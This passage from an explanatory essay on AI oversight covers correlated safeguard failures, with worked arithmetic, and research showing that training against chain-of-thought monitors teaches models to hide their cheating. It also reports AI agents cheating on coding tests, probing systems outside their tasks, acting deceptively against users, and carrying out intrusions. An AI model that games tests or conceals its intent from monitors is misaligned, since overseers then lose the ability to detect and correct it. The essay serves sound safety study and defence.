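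The Mythos 5 result is the best evidence in these cases that oversight can make up for poor training, but it is weaker than the drop from 25.8% to 0.1% makes it look. Anthropic had used Siren to tune auto mode, so part of the test ran auto mode on the kind of material used to tune it. The system prompt also relies on training. Even if a model ran each of 1,700 scenarios once with no misaligned use, its true rate in such scenarios could still be nearly 0.2%. Anthropic warns that the results aren't estimates of real-world risk and that these measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

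### When both safeguards fail together

OpenAI's technical report calls for "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit harm, so that agents would have to get past all of them at once. How much this helps depends mostly on how independent the controls are.

Suppose agents with no safeguards would carry out 1,000 harmful actions, and training and oversight would each fail to stop 10% of them. If the failures are independent, both safeguards miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and 10 harmful actions get through.

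Now suppose that a shared cause makes both safeguards fail in 5% of cases. Each still misses 10% overall, so each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. Failures in those cases are independent, so both safeguards miss the same action only about 0.3% of the time. The total is about 5.3%, so 53 of 1,000 harmful actions get through instead of 10.

In general, if each safeguard misses a share *m* of cases and a common cause accounts for a share *c*, the share that both miss is

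*c* + (*m* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*).

The table shows what happens when the developer adds a third safeguard that also misses 10%.

| Safeguards | Harmful actions that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 100 |
| Two, fully independent | 10 |
| Two, with a shared cause that blinds both in 5% of cases | 53 |
| Three, all with that shared cause | 50 |
| The same two, plus a third that is independent of both | 5 |

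The third safeguard is equally good in the last two rows, but it stops only three more actions if it has the same blind spot and 47 or 48 more if it doesn't. Improving an existing safeguard is limited in the same way, because 50 actions would still get through even if oversight never failed outside the shared 5%. A developer with two decent safeguards may therefore gain more by finding out what could defeat both than by making either one better at catching the kinds of actions it already catches.

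The 5% is only an assumption, but the earlier cases suggest several causes that could produce such an overlap.

A monitor built from the same model as the agent may excuse the same conduct. A wrong assumption about the setting can weaken several safeguards at once. In the four intrusions that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines, the false belief that the tests were offline weakened the sandbox, the instructions and the models' judgement. The agent's own reasoning can also mislead its overseer, as Mythos 5's did with the offline monitor.

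Sometimes a single decision disables several safeguards at once. One choice about how to run ExploitGym switched off OpenAI's classifiers, production system prompt and auto-review, which the company might list as three layers.

People can also share blind spots. Shah and colleagues recommend that a safeguard be tested by a different team from the one that built it, because the builders may overlook the same attacks in testing that they overlooked in design. Their recommendation concerns misuse by outsiders, but it applies equally well to misconduct by the model.

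The calculation counts each harmful action as a single attempt. An agent with 100 independent chances, each with a 1% probability of getting past both safeguards, would succeed at least once about 63% of the time unless someone stopped it first. Repeated attempts can therefore defeat even independent safeguards, which is a good reason to respond to failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### How training can hide misconduct from a monitor

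Developers can also create a shared failure by using a monitor to train the model it watches. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns one point 30% of the time, and cheating always earns one point. The developer then deducts a point whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the model's chain of thought. Cheating openly now earns nothing, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, and cheating without writing down the plan earns a full point. If the model ever cheats silently, training will reinforce that behavior.

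Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its cheating from that monitor. They had found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught cheating better than one that saw only its actions, which made it tempting to train against the reasoning as well. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how the model worked on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing the required function, and lost reward when the monitor detected cheating in its chain of thought. The model learned to keep cheating without making it obvious in its reasoning. The developer would have seen fewer alerts and might have concluded that the training had worked.

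The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the general argument in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly encourages better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz concluded from this that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on whatever they use to see how the model reached that output.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues against such a strict rule. It mainly argues that all alignment training already uses imperfect detectors, such as reward models, and has mostly produced models that behave well. The essay quotes the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on a model's internals forbidden. Nanda thinks this depends on facts that researchers haven't yet established.

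The essay accepts that the danger Baker and colleagues found is real. It proposes that developers train against some detectors, preferably strong and varied ones, and keep others purely for evaluation. A model that had only learned to satisfy the first group might then fail the second. The author offers this as a tentative best guess and says only a few results suggest that training against strong, varied detectors may be safe.

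The proposal is reasonable, but it works only if the reserved detectors would notice what the others miss. Two monitors built from the same model could have the same blind spot, and training against one could then teach the monitored model to satisfy both. John Wentworth, whom the essay cites as the consistent opponent, takes the opposite position and objects even to training on outputs, because that too rewards bad behaviour that looks good. Few developers could follow this advice, since it would rule out most of the methods that produce today's assistants.

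Caution about training on the chain of thought still seems wise, because developers have many ways to reward good actions but few other ways to see what a model intends. Developers can also train on it by accident, as Anthropic did in some training runs.

### Whether the reasoning is still worth reading

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative even when nobody penalises the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) trained models, including two versions of OpenAI's open gpt-oss, with rewards that differed from the stated task. It then tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's reasoning when the model was pursuing the reward instead of the task.

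The monitors did poorly on every task and model. The study scored them by g-mean², the share of bad runs a monitor catches multiplied by the share of harmless runs it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and a coin flip scores 0.25. In most of the worst failures, the monitor let a bad run pass after judging that its reasoning fitted the stated task.

Replacing a weak monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised two versions of the score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In a judging task, the models had learned a bias about which model had written an answer. The stronger monitor caught no more cases than the weaker one because the models' reasoning rarely mentioned the bias. Monitors did better when a model's reasoning stayed long and included a draft of its answer. A company can't solve this problem just by buying a better monitor, because a monitor can't find information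 that is missing from the reasoning it reads.

The Hugging Face agents gave the opposite result, since they planned their deception openly, and AISI's tests fell in between.

The type of misconduct may explain much of this difference. An agent can prefer one model's answers without planning anything, so the preference need not appear in its reasoning. Breaking into a company over several days takes many steps, and an agent that works mainly in text probably has to keep track of them in writing. If so, as long as models need to write out their plans, reasoning text is most useful for detecting the long, deliberate operations that would do the most damage, and much less useful for detecting learned habits.

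### How monitoring can improve training

Monitoring also helps developers find and correct faults in training. OpenAI reviewed old reasoning records and found that it had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing systems outside their tasks. Without those records, staff might have fixed the package service but kept rewarding the behaviour that led agents to exploit it. Anthropic likewise found the flawed environments behind its spring freeze by checking what models did in them.

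Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* bases a safety strategy on this loop. It argues that developers who can't solve alignment may still be able to catch a misaligned model and fix it, much as the bumpers in a bowling alley keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter. The strategy can work even if the first attempts at alignment fail, but only if safeguards reliably detect the failures and the damage done before detection is small enough to recover from.

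How the developer responds to a warning matters as much as receiving it. If a task rewarded cheating, the developer can remove the incentive by fixing the task. Punishing every flagged run leaves that incentive in place and also gives the model a reason to avoid detection by the monitor, as in Baker's experiment.

Using a monitor to accept or reject finished models is less risky than training models against it. Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and the monitor misses 10% of the faulty models but never flags a sound one. If the developer discards every flagged model, about 9% of the rest are faulty. If the developer instead trains every flagged model until the alerts stop, and the faulty models learn only to hide the fault, half of the final models are faulty and the monitor flags none of them.

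OpenAI now plans to set severity thresholds during reinforcement learning to determine whether staff contain the model immediately, correct the training while it continues, or make changes before the next run. The company has also added systems that score alignment during training. These systems could cause the problem Wentworth describes if models learn to satisfy them without behaving better, so OpenAI will need some tests that play no part in the reward.

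The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would examine whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause.

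The most informative experiment METR suggests is to remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. If removing the tasks that rewarded misconduct also stops the misconduct, the developer has good evidence that those tasks caused it. Outside researchers would need access to the models and their training data, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
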